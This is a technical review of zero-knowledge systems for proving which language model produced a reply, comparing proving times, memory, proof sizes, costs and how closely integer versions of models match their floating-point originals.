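Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, using texts of 2,048 tokens. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the prover took 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) and used 23.1 gigabytes of memory. The proof was 188 kilobytes long, and checking it took 3.95 seconds. The prover also needed about 16 minutes to commit to the weights, which it does only once. Proving time rose much more slowly than model size. OPT-13B has about a hundred times as many weights as OPT-125M, but its proof took less than ten times as long. Rounding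 to integers barely affected the models' ability to predict text.

Those 13 minutes cover one pass. If the clinic's provider took that long to prove each token of a 250-token reply, proving the whole reply would take about 56 hours.

The released software also has a flaw that is not in the protocol Sun and colleagues describe. Xia and colleagues ran a refactored version of the public code and found that it did not tie the weight values to the claim being proved. When they changed only the weights, the proof still passed. A customer who relied on that code would have learned nothing about which model had answered, so an auditor should ask which software produced a proof.

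### Proving GPT-2 on a server processor

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller model, GPT-2, and no GPU. It proved one pass of the model in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server processor, compared with 4,026 seconds for the ZKML compiler on the same machine. The proof was 101 kilobytes and took 0.35 seconds to check.

Like the systems that check a division with a remainder, zkGPT takes the result of a division or square root from the prover, as "advice", and only checks that it lies in the right range. To show that 5 is the square root of 30, rounded to the nearest integer, it is enough to check that 4 × 30 = 120 lies between 9² = 81 and 11² = 121. These range checks replaced the hundreds or thousands of equations that some earlier systems used for each operation, but a model needs so many range checks that they became the bottleneck.

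Constraint fusion reduces their number. Normalisation needs the standard deviation of a list of numbers, and the obvious method rounds three times, once for the average, once for the variance and once for the square root. Each rounding needs its own range check. Qu and colleagues substitute the formulas into one another and round only at the end. For a list of n numbers x with total S, the rounded standard deviation σ is correct if

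n³(2σ − 1)² ≤ 4 Σ(nx − S)² < n³(2σ + 1)²

For the list (8, 4, 4, 4, 0), the middle expression is 3,200. With σ = 3 the bounds are 3,125 and 6,125, so the check passes. With σ = 2 the upper bound is 3,125, so it fails. Rounding at every step would have produced 2, because the variance of 6.4 becomes 6, whose square root is 2.45. The true value is 2.53, which rounds to 3, so fusion is more accurate and also takes less computation to prove. It roughly halves the number of range checks for normalisation and GELU, and cuts them by nearly a third in attention. Fusion stops at the exponentials in softmax because a lookup table needs an integer input.

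Circuit squeeze addresses a different problem. Adding processor threads did little to speed up provers based on GKR. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the random numbers for one layer depend on the layer before, so all threads must finish a layer before any can start the next. A neural network produces a circuit with many thin layers, so the threads spend much of their time waiting for one another.

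The prover has already committed to the rounded result of every step as advice, so the circuit can check each step using only its committed inputs and output, and it doesn't have to check the steps in order. Qu and colleagues therefore place the checks for the whole network side by side, which makes the circuit wide and shallow. They also combine many matrix products into one sumcheck.

Without constraint fusion, the proof took 33.2 seconds instead of 21.8, mainly because the lookups took 22.4 seconds instead of 12.1. Without circuit squeeze, it took 36.5 seconds, and the sumchecks for the circuit's layers took 20.3 seconds instead of 5.7. Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic when the model runs without a proof, but they took little of the proving time. The researchers cut the time for all of them from 9.8 seconds to 1.5, on a single thread, by using the small range of quantised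 values to replace most multiplications with additions.

Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100. They argue that their own system uses its hardware better, since the A100 can do about 30 times as many floating-point operations per second as their processor. That ratio probably overstates the A100's advantage, because provers like zkLLM run almost entirely on the GPU's integer units and don't use the tensor cores that account for most of its rated speed.

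The proof also leaves out the model's first step, which converts input tokens into lists of numbers called embeddings. It treats them as public, but a customer who doesn't have the model's embedding table cannot tell whether the embeddings represent the question they asked. The proof covers a single pass over a short text, which Xia and colleagues infer was 32 tokens long.

### One proof for a whole reply

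Repeating such a proof for every token wastes most of the work. Suppose the clinic's question is 100 tokens long and the reply 250. The first pass covers 100 tokens, the next 101, and so on up to 349, which adds up to 56,125 token positions.

Providers avoid this when they run a model by storing the results for earlier tokens and computing only what is new. A prover could do the same, but it would then have to prove, as in a zkVM, that every value read from storage was the one the model had stored there, which also takes a lot of computation.

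*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finished reply and proves that the model would have produced it. This takes only one pass of the model, because a transformer's causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. Suppose the question is "A B C" and the reply is "D E". When the model runs once over "A B C D", its scores for the token after C are the same as if it had seen only "A B C", so the one pass gives the scores for both D and E. With greedy decoding, the proof must then show that D had the highest score after C, and E after D. For the clinic's reply, a single pass over 349 positions replaces separate passes over a total of 56,125.

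DeepProve, developed mainly at the company Lagrange Labs, proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The team reports this is 20 to 60 times faster than the previous state of the art. Spreading the work across several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute and reduces the memory each machine needs, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

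When Xia and colleagues repeated one of the Gemma 3 tests on their own server, they got 57.1 tokens a minute, close to the 64 the developers had reported. But their figure leaves out the time the prover spends building its witness by running the integer version of the model. With that step included, the 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, or about 19 tokens a minute. The lower figure is the better estimate of how long a customer would wait.

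*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also proves a whole transcript in one pass, and extends the idea to agents, which are models that call outside tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A provider that served the right model could still mislead a customer by inventing a tool's results. zkAgent therefore ties each tool result into the proof, either with a proof that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or with a zkVM proof that a program produced it. The proof also covers steps at both ends of the model that zkGPT left out, including turning tokens into embeddings and choosing the next token.

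A transcript can be proved in one pass over the finished text, but that pass must match the ones that generated it. If the quantisation scale depended on the text, adding tokens at the end could change the rounded values of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues therefore derive the scales from the weights alone. On GPT-2 with 512 tokens, they report 0.40 seconds of proving per token, 767 times faster than zkGPT. Most of that speedup presumably comes from replacing one proof per token with a single proof. Proving a real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds.

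### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why producing a proof takes so much longer than running the model.

- Proofs need larger numbers. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and even the small fields of newer provers, such as Solberg's, take 31 to 64 bits.
- The witness is much larger than the model, because it includes every intermediate value and every lookup. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training on new data) for a model with 7 billion weights, one prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, processing one layer at a time. The weights themselves take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.
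- The prover has to commit to all this data, and each commitment must process every value. With one hash-based scheme, committing to and opening a single polynomial of 268 million coefficients took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.
- The data often doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover has to move it out and later load it again to open the commitments.

### Which costs grow with the text

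Xia and colleagues timed the stages of six provers to find out how much each kind of work contributes. The clearest result came from VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning that uses the same methods as zkLLM. They ran it on a model with 7 billion weights and varied only the length of the text.

| Stage | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening the intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
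| Whole proof | 38.0 s | 253 s |

The time to open the weights stays the same as the text gets longer, because sumcheck leaves only one value of each matrix's polynomial to open. If W is a matrix of weights and X a matrix with one column per token, a longer text adds columns to X but leaves W unchanged, so the prover opens the same weights at the same number of points. But the number of intermediate values grows with the length of the text, and the size of the attention grids grows with its square.

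The zkLLM measurements follow the same pattern. When Xia and colleagues doubled the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the time to prove one layer of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 rose from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds. Opening took about 12 seconds at both lengths, but the time to build the witness rose from about 11 seconds to 21. The weights therefore account for a large share of the proving time for a short question, while the intermediate values account for most of it for a long document.

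The slowest stage of proving varies between systems. In ZKTorch, commitment took the largest share of the time, at 56 per cent. In DeepProve, the largest share went to a mixture of lookups and sumchecks that the software's timers could not separate. Removing one bottleneck also tends to expose another. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, including keeping data on the GPU instead of swapping it to disk. Some changes saved a second or two, but others added as much, and the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

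Memory sets a harder limit than speed. Moving data took at most 8 per cent of proving time wherever the researchers could measure it, but some proofs could not run at all. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it failed on a 40-gigabyte card but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. DeepProve also failed on the smaller card when proving Gemma 3, which has only 270 million weights, because committing to the model's large vocabulary table took too much memory. It worked on the larger card, but its use of the server's main memory rose from 60 gigabytes for 64 tokens to 260 for 1,024.

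*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits inference into reusable operations, each with its own non-interactive proof, and combines these proofs into one for the whole model.

### Why the published figures do not line up

Published times for the same prover and model can differ by a factor of four. Sun and colleagues report 620 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which compares zkLLM with its own faster method, gives 388.3 seconds. Xia and colleagues used a different type of A100 card and the refactored code, and their time for one layer implies about 1,530 seconds for all 32.

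Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. Xia and colleagues converted the reported results to seconds per token, and the table below uses the same conversion.

| System | Model and weights | Tokens covered | Hardware | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | one A100 GPU | 0.39 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 32 | 16-core processor | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | whole sequence | server processor | 0.34 s |
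| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | whole sequence | server processor | 0.70 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 124 million | 512 | server processor | 0.40 s |

The results in the last column aren't directly comparable, even though they make a model with 13 billion weights look easier to prove than one with 124 million. zkLLM ran on a GPU and spread the fixed work of opening the weights over 2,048 tokens, while zkGPT spread it over 32. zkGPT rounds values to 16 bits and DeepProve to 12. The security levels also differ. The elliptic curve in zkGPT provides about 100 bits, less than the 128 that the Ethereum Foundation is asking zkVM developers to reach.

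For zkLLM and zkGPT, "token" refers to tokens the model read, while for DeepProve and zkAgent it includes the tokens of the reply. Each zkLLM or zkGPT proof covers the choice of at most one new token. At DeepProve's peak rate for Gemma 3, proving a 250-token reply would take nearly three minutes, not counting the time to prove the question or build the witness.

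## How large a model can be proved today, and at what price?

DeepProve and zkAgent proved models with 124 to 270 million weights. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in 2025, has 400 billion, and in November 2026 FlashProve proved runs of it on a single GPU. Solberg's Sable came out the same month and proves models with about 30 billion weights. FlashProve hides the weights but works on short texts, and each proof covers one token by default. Sable hides nothing but covers whole replies, including long ones. Sable's published overhead is lower, but proving a token with it costs more than twice as much. Both differences come largely from the models and baselines the two teams chose.

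### Proving 400 billion weights on one GPU

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at MIT, EPFL and StarkWare, the company behind the Starknet rollup, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* reports that Anthropic credits its Claude models with the improvements to the system, which came from applying tools from the cryptographic literature in new ways.

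Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer has many blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that picks which ones each token will use. A dense network uses every weight for every token. By Solberg's count, one token uses 16.15 billion of Maverick's 400.7 billion weights, so the prover has about 4 per cent as many multiplications by weights to prove as it would for a dense model of the same size. The proof must also cover the router's choices, or a provider could send tokens to the wrong experts.

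FlashProve starts from a third party's published 4-bit version of Maverick. It replaces the model with an integer function that uses tables for the non-linear steps and does not always choose the same token as the original. The prover works in the Goldilocks field, the integers modulo a prime just below 2⁶⁴. A prime of that size leaves plenty of room for large sums, but each multiplication takes more work than with the 31-bit primes of many recent provers.

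The proof is an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover writes long tables and the verifier reads only a few random entries of each. FlashProve stretches these tables and commits to them with Merkle trees, as Sable does. The verifier then uses a proximity test to check that each committed table is a stretched list, or very close to one. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, places the system in the same family as STARK rollups such as Starknet, and Anthropic expects that it, too, will withstand quantum computers.

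Even at four bits each, Maverick's weights take up about 200 gigabytes, too much for the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100, the data-centre GPU in Anthropic's tests. The prover therefore keeps the weights in the server's main memory and passes them through the GPU in layer-sized pieces. It needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

This streaming is worthwhile only if many requests share it. The prover handles finished requests in batches, each request a window of up to 1,024 tokens. Razzaq reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request and about 110 for a batch of 24, which takes about 221 seconds. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens a second, but that size is unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card, according to Anthropic's performance guide. These speeds fit a fixed time of roughly 50 seconds per batch plus 7 or 8 seconds per request. The fixed part presumably includes loading the weights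 and opening their commitment, which do not take longer for longer texts, as Xia and colleagues found for VeriLoRA.

Anthropic's report compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve needs about 59 seconds for one request on its own, making it about 870 times faster. Its full batch speed is more than 5,000 times VerInf's, but much of that gain comes from sharing the fixed work among 24 requests.

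### A commitment that wears out

The provider commits to the integer weights before proving anything. This takes about 39 minutes, and each customer then downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once. The random padding that keeps the weights secret protects only a limited number of openings. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, or about 16.5 million requests, in line with the 16 million that Anthropic quotes. After that, the provider has to commit again.

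In practice this limit matters little, because one H100 running continuously with full batches would take nearly five years to use up a commitment. But the limit is on the number of batches, so a provider that proved each request separately would reach it after 688,127 requests.

The padding hides only the model's weights. Infobae reports that the architecture stays visible and that, according to Anthropic, the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk this version does not address. A provider that considers its number of layers or experts a trade secret could not use FlashProve in its current form.

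Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Because the extra threads save only about four seconds per proof, a clinic with 1,000 proofs would finish sooner by checking 24 at once, one per thread. With enough memory, this would take about 15 minutes, compared with nearly five hours if it checked them one at a time on all 24 threads.

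### Which tokens a proof covers

FlashProve's speed counts every token in the window, and most of those are text the model has read, not generated. Under the default policy, a proof shows only that the token given is the integer model's greedy choice after that window, meaning the token with the highest score. Solberg describes this policy in the Sable paper, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, confirms that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. At that rate, a batch of 24 covers 24 new tokens in 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. To cover all 250 tokens of its reply, the clinic would need 250 proofs, about 4.7 gigabytes in total.

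An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in a single proof. Ticong reports no measurable difference in speed, as expected, because one pass over the finished text already produces the scores after every token, as in DeepProve. The check is weaker, though, because a token only has to meet a looser criterion than being the model's first choice, so a provider can make some changes to the reply without failing.

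Neither policy covers random sampling or shows that the model had finished its reply. If M's answer to the clinic ended with a warning about a drug interaction, a provider or a router could remove that last sentence and still supply a valid proof of the rest. A customer can spot a reply that breaks off mid-sentence, but not one cut at the end of a paragraph.

The 1,024-token window also rules out most long conversations and documents, and the software accepts only mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic labels the published code an unmaintained research artifact and, according to Ticong, has announced no plans to add it to its commercial services. Its reasons for building the system go beyond customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes its view that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

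### Sable: whole replies from open models

Solberg designed Sable to prove every part of the reply that FlashProve leaves unproved. Sable's proof covers each generated token, the rule for when the model stops, and the random draws when the temperature is above zero.

To make random draws checkable, the customer supplies a one-time random value, and the software derives a seed from it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the software lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, and the seed gives a position on that line. A position of 0.7 falls in the second token's stretch, from 0.665 to 0.910, so the model must pick that token. The provider cannot keep drawing until it gets a reply it likes, because it does not choose the seed alone.

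This only works if the model gives exactly the same scores every time. Sable therefore defines an integer version of the model in which the inputs determine every rounding, softmax and sampling draw. A fixed program converts the published weights into this version, whose token choices differ somewhat from the original's. The proof describes what the customer received only if the provider serves the integer version.

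Sable's prime is just above 2 billion, so it fits in one GPU register, but a language model's sums can approach it. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, a quarter of the prime. If a sum could pass the prime, a dishonest prover could cheat as with the false quotient modulo 101. Solberg attaches a bound to every equation in the circuit and proves that neither side can reach the prime, so an equation that holds in the field also holds for ordinary integers.

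The small prime also limits each lookup argument to about two billion lookups. Running Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, on a 16,384-token text takes about 700 billion lookups, some 300 times that limit, so Sable splits them into more than 650 chunks, each with its own column of counts.

The same run produces about 600 billion values to commit to. At four bytes each they would fill 2.4 terabytes, far more than a GPU can hold. The prover has to commit to all of them before the Fiat–Shamir transform yields any random test points, so it cannot finish proving one layer and discard its values before starting the next. Sable goes through the model twice. The first pass runs the model and commits to each layer's values. The second works backwards from the output, recomputing each layer's values and proving that layer, so the GPU never holds more than one layer's witness at a time.

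On a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a newer card than the H100, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Proving four 4,096-token texts together took 253 seconds, and proving one 16,384-token text took 398 seconds. Both runs cover the same number of tokens, but the long text takes more time because its attention grids are larger. At 16,384 tokens, attention accounts for about half of the work.

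A mixture of experts helped Sable much less than it helped FlashProve. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token, yet Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, hardly less than for the dense model. Per active weight and token, FlashProve was 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on this model. When a model uses few weights per token, attention, rounding and lookups take up a larger share of the proving time because they do not shrink with the number of active weights.

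### Why Sable needs open weights

Roughly 19,000 proofs reveal Sable's committed weights, and a single GPU would need less than three weeks to produce them at 92.5 seconds per proof. This leak makes the scheme unsuitable for closed models, but it doesn't harm a provider of Qwen, whose weights are already public.

Because the weights are open, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment, a plain Merkle root, from the published model. A clinic or its auditor can therefore confirm that the commitment belongs to Qwen2.5-32B without asking the provider. The root can also be reused indefinitely, because it has no secret to protect.

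An auditor with an open model could rerun it instead of checking a proof. Sable's version of the model uses only integers, so a rerun gives exactly the same tokens, and it would take about two seconds on the GPU that made the proof. The proof is useful to a verifier without such a GPU, because one processor core can check it in 19 to 56 seconds, depending on the model. It also lets someone settle a disagreement years later without setting up the model again.

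The proofs are large, from 106 to 477 MiB. The one for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB, down from 360 MiB before Solberg arranged for tensors to share Merkle paths and made other savings. Solberg plans to address the size with recursion, as rollups do. A second proof would show that the large proof passes its check, and a zero-knowledge layer would go on the outside. The check is mainly hashing, about 4.2 million steps of the hash function BLAKE3. Sable already has a circuit that takes 2.8 microseconds to prove each step, not counting the commitments, or about 12 seconds for all of them. The rest of the recursive prover does not exist yet, and until it does, Sable suits auditors of open models better than ordinary customers.

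### What the overhead is measured against

Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time per token as vLLM, and about 94 times as much when the vLLM server was under its heaviest load. The ratio is higher when the server used for comparison is more efficient. Solberg measured Sable against a serving engine written for Sable's own integer model and reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times.

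The published speeds allow a rough check of the two baselines.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Weights used per token | 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Proving speed, tokens a second | 110 | 44 |
| Published overhead | 72–94 | 41–50 |
| Implied speed without proofs, tokens a second per GPU | 8,000–10,300 | 1,800–2,200 |

Multiplying the last row by the weights used per token gives 130 to 170 trillion weight multiplications per second for Anthropic's baseline and 60 to 70 trillion for Solberg's. Anthropic's server therefore did about two to three times as much work per second, even though Solberg had the newer card. Sable's overhead would be around 90 to 120 instead of 41 to 50 if measured against a server as fast as Anthropic's. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does on dense models, and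 FlashProve's time includes hiding the weights.

Anthropic's figure also depends on its baseline, which is the speed at which vLLM processes a prompt. The GPU handles many prompt tokens at once, but generating a reply takes a separate pass for each token and uses the hardware less efficiently. If generation ran at a fifth of the prompt-processing speed, the overhead for those tokens would be about 14 to 19 times. Prompt processing is the right baseline for judging the proof system, because the prover also works through a finished text in one go. For a provider estimating how much proofs would add to its costs, the right baseline is all the GPU time a typical request takes, which would give a lower ratio.

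*AViD Workshop 2026* summarizes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, from the group that built the ZKML compiler, on how research in the last two years has made real-time proofs for the largest models more plausible. Today, though, a provider would need another 72 to 94 GPUs running FlashProve to keep up with one GPU that reads prompts. Adding GPUs would prevent a backlog but would not shorten the wait for a single proof, which is at least a minute when the GPU handles one request and nearly four minutes when it handles a full batch.

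The startup Attestable reports proving 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model from FlashProve's, according to Infobae. It has not published its code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. These speeds are hard to interpret without knowing the model's size. At FlashProve's speed per active weight, one H100 would prove 77 tokens a second for a model that uses 23 billion weights per token, and 53 for one that uses 34 billion. If Attestable's model uses fewer weights per token than that, or if it ran on several GPUs, its prover is slower than FlashProve.

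### The price of a million tokens

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, or about $15.60 per million tokens, using public GPU prices. The proof took 92.5 seconds, which implies a GPU price of about $2.49 an hour. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, so if an H100 cost the same $2.49 an hour, proving a million tokens would cost about $6.30. Rental prices vary, and at $4 an hour the cost would be about $10.

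| Prover and model | Text | Proving time | Price per million tokens at $2.49 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221 s | $6.30 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | one request of 1,024 | 59 s | $39.70 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | one of 4,096 | 92.5 s | $15.60 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | four of 4,096 | 253 s | $10.70 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | one of 16,384 | 398 s | $16.80 |
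| Sable, Qwen3-32B | one of 4,096 | 121.8 s | $20.60 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | one of 4,096 | 84.7 s | $14.30 |

FlashProve's lower price comes mainly from Maverick's design, which uses only some of the model's weights for each token. For every billion weights that a token uses, proving a million tokens costs about 39 cents with FlashProve on Maverick and 49 cents with Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. At FlashProve's rate, a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $158 per million tokens if FlashProve could handle it. The cost of a proof therefore depends much more on how many weights each token uses than on the model's total size.

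The prover has to process the prompt as well as the reply, so a proof at $6.30 per million tokens can cost more than a reply from gpt-6-sol, for which OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens in the price list of Miao and colleagues. For a request that fills FlashProve's window with a prompt of 774 tokens and a reply of 250, the proof costs about 0.65 cents. The customer pays 0.25 cents for the reply at gpt-6-sol's price, or about 0.01 cents at gpt-6-luna's price of 50 cents per million. The proof would therefore cost 2.6 times as much as the reply from gpt-6-sol and about 50 times as much as the reply from gpt-6-luna. OpenAI does not publish how many weights its models use per token, so the real cost of proving them could be well above or below this.

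That calculation assumes the optional policy, in which one proof covers the whole reply. Under the default policy, 250 proofs of full windows would cost about $1.60, for a reply that sells for a quarter of a cent.

Besides GPU time, there is the expense of sending and checking the proofs. Proofs for a million tokens take up about 18 gigabytes with FlashProve and 35 with Sable on 4,096-token requests. At 5 cents a gigabyte, sending them would add $0.90 with FlashProve and $1.75 with Sable. Checking them would keep one of the customer's processor cores busy for almost six hours with FlashProve and little more than one with Sable. A Sable proof is much larger, but it covers four times as many tokens and takes about as long to check as a FlashProve proof.

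## Is the model that is proved the model that is served?

FlashProve and Sable prove an integer version of a model, while most providers serve models in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose the clinic's provider answers with the floating-point M and later tries to prove the reply with the integer M. The proof will usually fail, even though the provider used the weights it advertised, because the two versions produce some different tokens. The floating-point version's output also varies from one run to the next.

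### Why the same request can get different replies

Most language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits of each number. Between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of 1/128, which are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078

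(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

Adding the small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round up to the next multiple, but adding 1 earlier means each small number is lost to rounding separately.

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU splits among many cores before combining the partial results. Serving software groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the GPU's routines split the sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of addition behind the clinic's reply therefore depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a routine that always gives the same result for the same batch does not help a customer whose request lands in a different batch each time.

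Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab consider varying load the main reason hosted models give different replies to the same request. Willison (2025) quotes their observation that services running on CPUs have the same problem. Replies can also differ because providers often store and reuse the results for the beginning of a prompt, which changes how many tokens the GPU processes together. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies these differences in requests sent one at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' tokens can affect which experts a token uses, because each expert has limited capacity.

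He's team ran one prompt 1,000 times through a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (Suiche, 2025, *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*).

Yuan and colleagues compared the test scores of four models, run with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answer to the same question varied by about 9,200 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that do not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and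 "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent, so the model chose a different word and generated the rest of the answer from there.

Providers can reduce this variation with some loss of efficiency. With 32-bit arithmetic, the reasoning model's accuracy on that test did not vary. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of 34.35 per cent for its own implementation and 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's. Someone with the same weights, hardware and software can then repeat a run exactly, which helps settle disputes by re-execution but does not make the run practical to prove.

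### Why provers use an integer model

A circuit for a floating-point sum would have to add the terms in the GPU's order and round after each addition, with a range check for every rounding. Qwen2.5-32B represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so a single entry of a matrix product could need about 5,000 roundings. In an integer model the sum is exact, so the order does not matter and the prover rounds only once, at the end. Solberg adds that proving the floating-point computation would first require fixing the order of every sum, which current GPU routines do not do.

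The statement that is practical to prove therefore concerns the integer model. How much this matters to a customer depends on how closely the integer model approximates the original.

### How close the integer models come

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the 16-bit originals on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Given the same preceding text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first at 86.3 per cent of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher. Solberg also ran two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

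| Model | Version | Same first-choice token | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Sable's integer model | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | Sable's integer model | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
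| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | Sable's integer model | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original more than the 8-bit floating-point version does, and serving even the 8-bit version without saying so is one of the shortcuts that audits look for. Serving the integer version can be different because the provider can announce it and commit to it, and anyone with the open weights can test it. A clinic that chose M because of other people's tests would need to know whether those tests covered the integer version.

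Test scores fell by at most 1.7 points, much less than one might expect from the disagreement on individual tokens. Part of the loss on GSM8K came from a change in style. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a meandering step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original, and those answers were wrong more often.

More precise integers would narrow the gap but make proofs slower. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg traced more than a third of the excess perplexity to the queries and keys, two sets of numbers in the attention layers that the integer model stores in 8 bits. Storing them in 12 bits would raise the proving time by an estimated 30 per cent for a text of 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent for 16,384 tokens. Most of the remaining excess has no confirmed cause.

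According to Solberg, Anthropic reports that FlashProve's integer version of Maverick chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4 per cent on another. These rates are lower than Sable's, although the models differ and FlashProve started from 4-bit weights. Anthropic ran no task benchmarks, so the effect on the quality of Maverick's answers is unknown.

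Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, built a prover on DeepProve's code and measured agreement of 84.8 to 84.9 per cent over 334,705 positions. An early version of their integer model wrote nonsense because the conversion software had limited the numbers in the main list passed from layer to layer to 12 bits each. Raising the limit to about 24 bits fixed this. A prover could have produced valid proofs for the nonsense, since a proof establishes only that the committed integer model gave the output. Lim and Yong therefore recommend reporting a model's fidelity separately from the soundness of its proofs.

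### How small differences add up over a reply

If two versions of a model choose the same token 93.2 per cent of the time, the better of FlashProve's two rates, and each token is independent, they would disagree on about 17 tokens in a 250-token reply. The chance that they agree on every token would be 0.932²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 44 million. Agreement should be higher on real replies, because a model's own text is usually more predictable to it than an encyclopedia's. But even at 99 per cent agreement, only about 8 replies in 100 would match throughout, and agreement would have to reach 99.7 per cent for half of them to match.

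Anthropic's researchers tested this on 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point inference. Ticong reports that none of them matched the integer model's greedy choice at every position. The researchers scored the replies without producing full proofs. FlashProve reads a finished reply in one pass, so a mismatch at one token does not affect the comparison at the next, but a proof that every token was the greedy choice still fails if any token was not.

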